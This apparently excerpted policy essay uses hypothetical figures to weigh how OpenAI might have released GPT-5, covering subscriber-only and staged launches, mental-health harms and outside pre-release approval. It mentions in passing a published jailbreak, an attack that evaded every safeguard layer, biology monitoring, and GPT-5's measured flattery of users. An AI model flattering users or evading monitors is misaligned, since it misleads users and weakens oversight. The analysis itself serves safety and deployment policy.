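Every number in this example is hypothetical. OpenAI can release GPT-5 to 20 million subscribers or to 700 million users. In either case, each person sends 20 messages a week, and one GPT-5 message in a million contributes to a serious everyday harm. Ten people in the world have both the skill and the intention to carry out a biological attack with the model's help. Eight of them would pay for a subscription, and each of the ten has a 1% chance of success in a year.

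| Hypothetical outcome | Subscribers only | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious everyday harms involving GPT-5 | 400 a week | 14,000 a week |
| Chance of at least one successful attack | 7.7% a year | 9.6% a year |
| Risk of loss of control | About the same | About the same |

Including everyone, rather than subscribers alone, raises the number of everyday harms 35-fold and the chance of an attack by a quarter, or two percentage points. That increase still matters a great deal when an attack could kill thousands of people, but better safeguards would reduce the risk more than a smaller audience would. If safeguards cut each attacker's chance of success to 0.1%, the yearly risk with everyone included would fall to about 1%. If someone published a working jailbreak that raised each attacker's chance to 10%, the yearly risk would be 57% with subscribers alone and 65% with everyone.

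The first row of the table is also incomplete, because free users who did not get GPT-5 would have kept using GPT-4o. Suppose 1.5 GPT-4o messages in a million contribute to a serious harm. The 680 million free users would suffer 20,400 such harms a week with GPT-4o and 13,600 with GPT-5, so withholding GPT-5 from them would cause 6,800 more a week. If GPT-5's true rate were 2 in a million instead, giving it to them would cause 6,800 more a week. With so many users, releasing a less safe model or delaying a safer one would do a lot of harm. For everyday harms, the decision therefore depends on how confident OpenAI could be that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o.

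### What other ways of releasing GPT-5 would have changed

OpenAI could have given GPT-5 to subscribers first. It would have learned how a large group used the system, and outside researchers would still have found the early jailbreaks. Payment details would also have made it harder for banned users to return under a new name. But results from subscribers do not fully predict results from free users. In OpenAI's early trials, for example, the model's flattery fell slightly more for paying users than for free ones. Most attackers with a serious plan could also have paid for access. The main drawback would have been that free users kept a model that flattered them more and gave worse health advice.

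Giving free users only gpt-5-main would have avoided most of that downside. They would still have received the improvements over GPT-4o, but only subscribers would have had access to the model OpenAI had designated High. OpenAI later showed that this was practical when it stopped switching free accounts to reasoning automatically, though it did not present that change as a safety measure.

The safety benefit would have been smaller than it first appears. Message limits already made it very hard for free users to ask detailed questions over several weeks, and OpenAI had promised biology monitoring for gpt-5-thinking but not for gpt-5-main. This option also would not have addressed the failures OpenAI later found in mental-health conversations, because they were in the fast default model. Free users would have lost the model that did best on urgent health questions.

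A longer trial with a small share of users seems like the obvious compromise. One per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users is 7 million people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so the trial would have included about 4,900 such users per week. Suppose 5% of them received a bad answer from one model, and 6.5% of an equally large group received one from the other. A week of data would probably have been enough to detect the difference, if OpenAI could reliably identify and grade the conversations.

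In August 2025 OpenAI had no published test for delusions or emotional dependence. Its early live trials of gpt-5-main produced figures on flattery because it had a way to measure flattery. Without a similar measure for delusions or emotional dependence, a trial could have run for months and revealed the problem only through complaints and a few shocking cases. OpenAI could have built a test from conversations with its older models while GPT-4o was still the default.

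OpenAI released the improved model on 3 October, eight weeks after the launch. Holding GPT-5 back until then would have left most people with GPT-4o instead of the launch version of gpt-5-main. That would probably have been worse for them, judging by OpenAI's limited evidence on mental-health emergencies. At the hypothetical rates above, eight more weeks of GPT-4o for 99% of users would have caused about 55,000 additional serious harms if GPT-5 was better, and prevented about as many if it was worse. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting makes sense only if the new model is more likely to be worse than better.

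This reasoning favours replacing GPT-4o quickly, but it applies only to everyday harms. In biology, delaying gpt-5-thinking by a few weeks would have endangered nobody and would have given OpenAI time to finish repairs it already knew were needed.

Outside approval could have made the biggest difference to those repairs. UK AISI and CAISI both tested GPT-5 before the release, but neither had the power to stop it. An approving body could have required OpenAI to block the attack that evaded every layer, and to prove that the fix worked, before anyone outside had access. It could also have asked for labelled tests of the monitor on GPT-5's own answers. This work might have taken days or weeks, so users would have waited longer for a better model, and the release would have depended on the approving body's skill and independence. A body that looked only at weapons and hacking would have missed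 the mental-health problem, just as OpenAI's framework did.

On a visit to Washington in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly open to mandatory testing before release. He added that the "right version matters a lot", according to a reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*. That leaves open whether testers could block a release or would only give advice, as they did in 2025.

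### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a smaller group first, at the request of the US government, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government framework for early access to new models was officially voluntary, but the article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

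The restriction did not last long. By August, newer versions of two of the GPT-5.6 models had replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI had held back a finished model and still brought it to a mass audience soon afterwards, which weakens any claim that a staged release of GPT-5 would have been impractical.

It is less clear that OpenAI should have done the same in 2025. It designated the GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cybersecurity, but GPT-5 was High only in biology, and only as a precaution. A few weeks of limited access are especially useful when a model is good at hacking, because defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get the same tool. Biological risks have no comparably quick fix, so a short delay for GPT-5 would have been useful mainly for fixing OpenAI's own safeguards. OpenAI could have delayed only gpt-5-thinking to do that, while giving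 everyone gpt-5-main in August.
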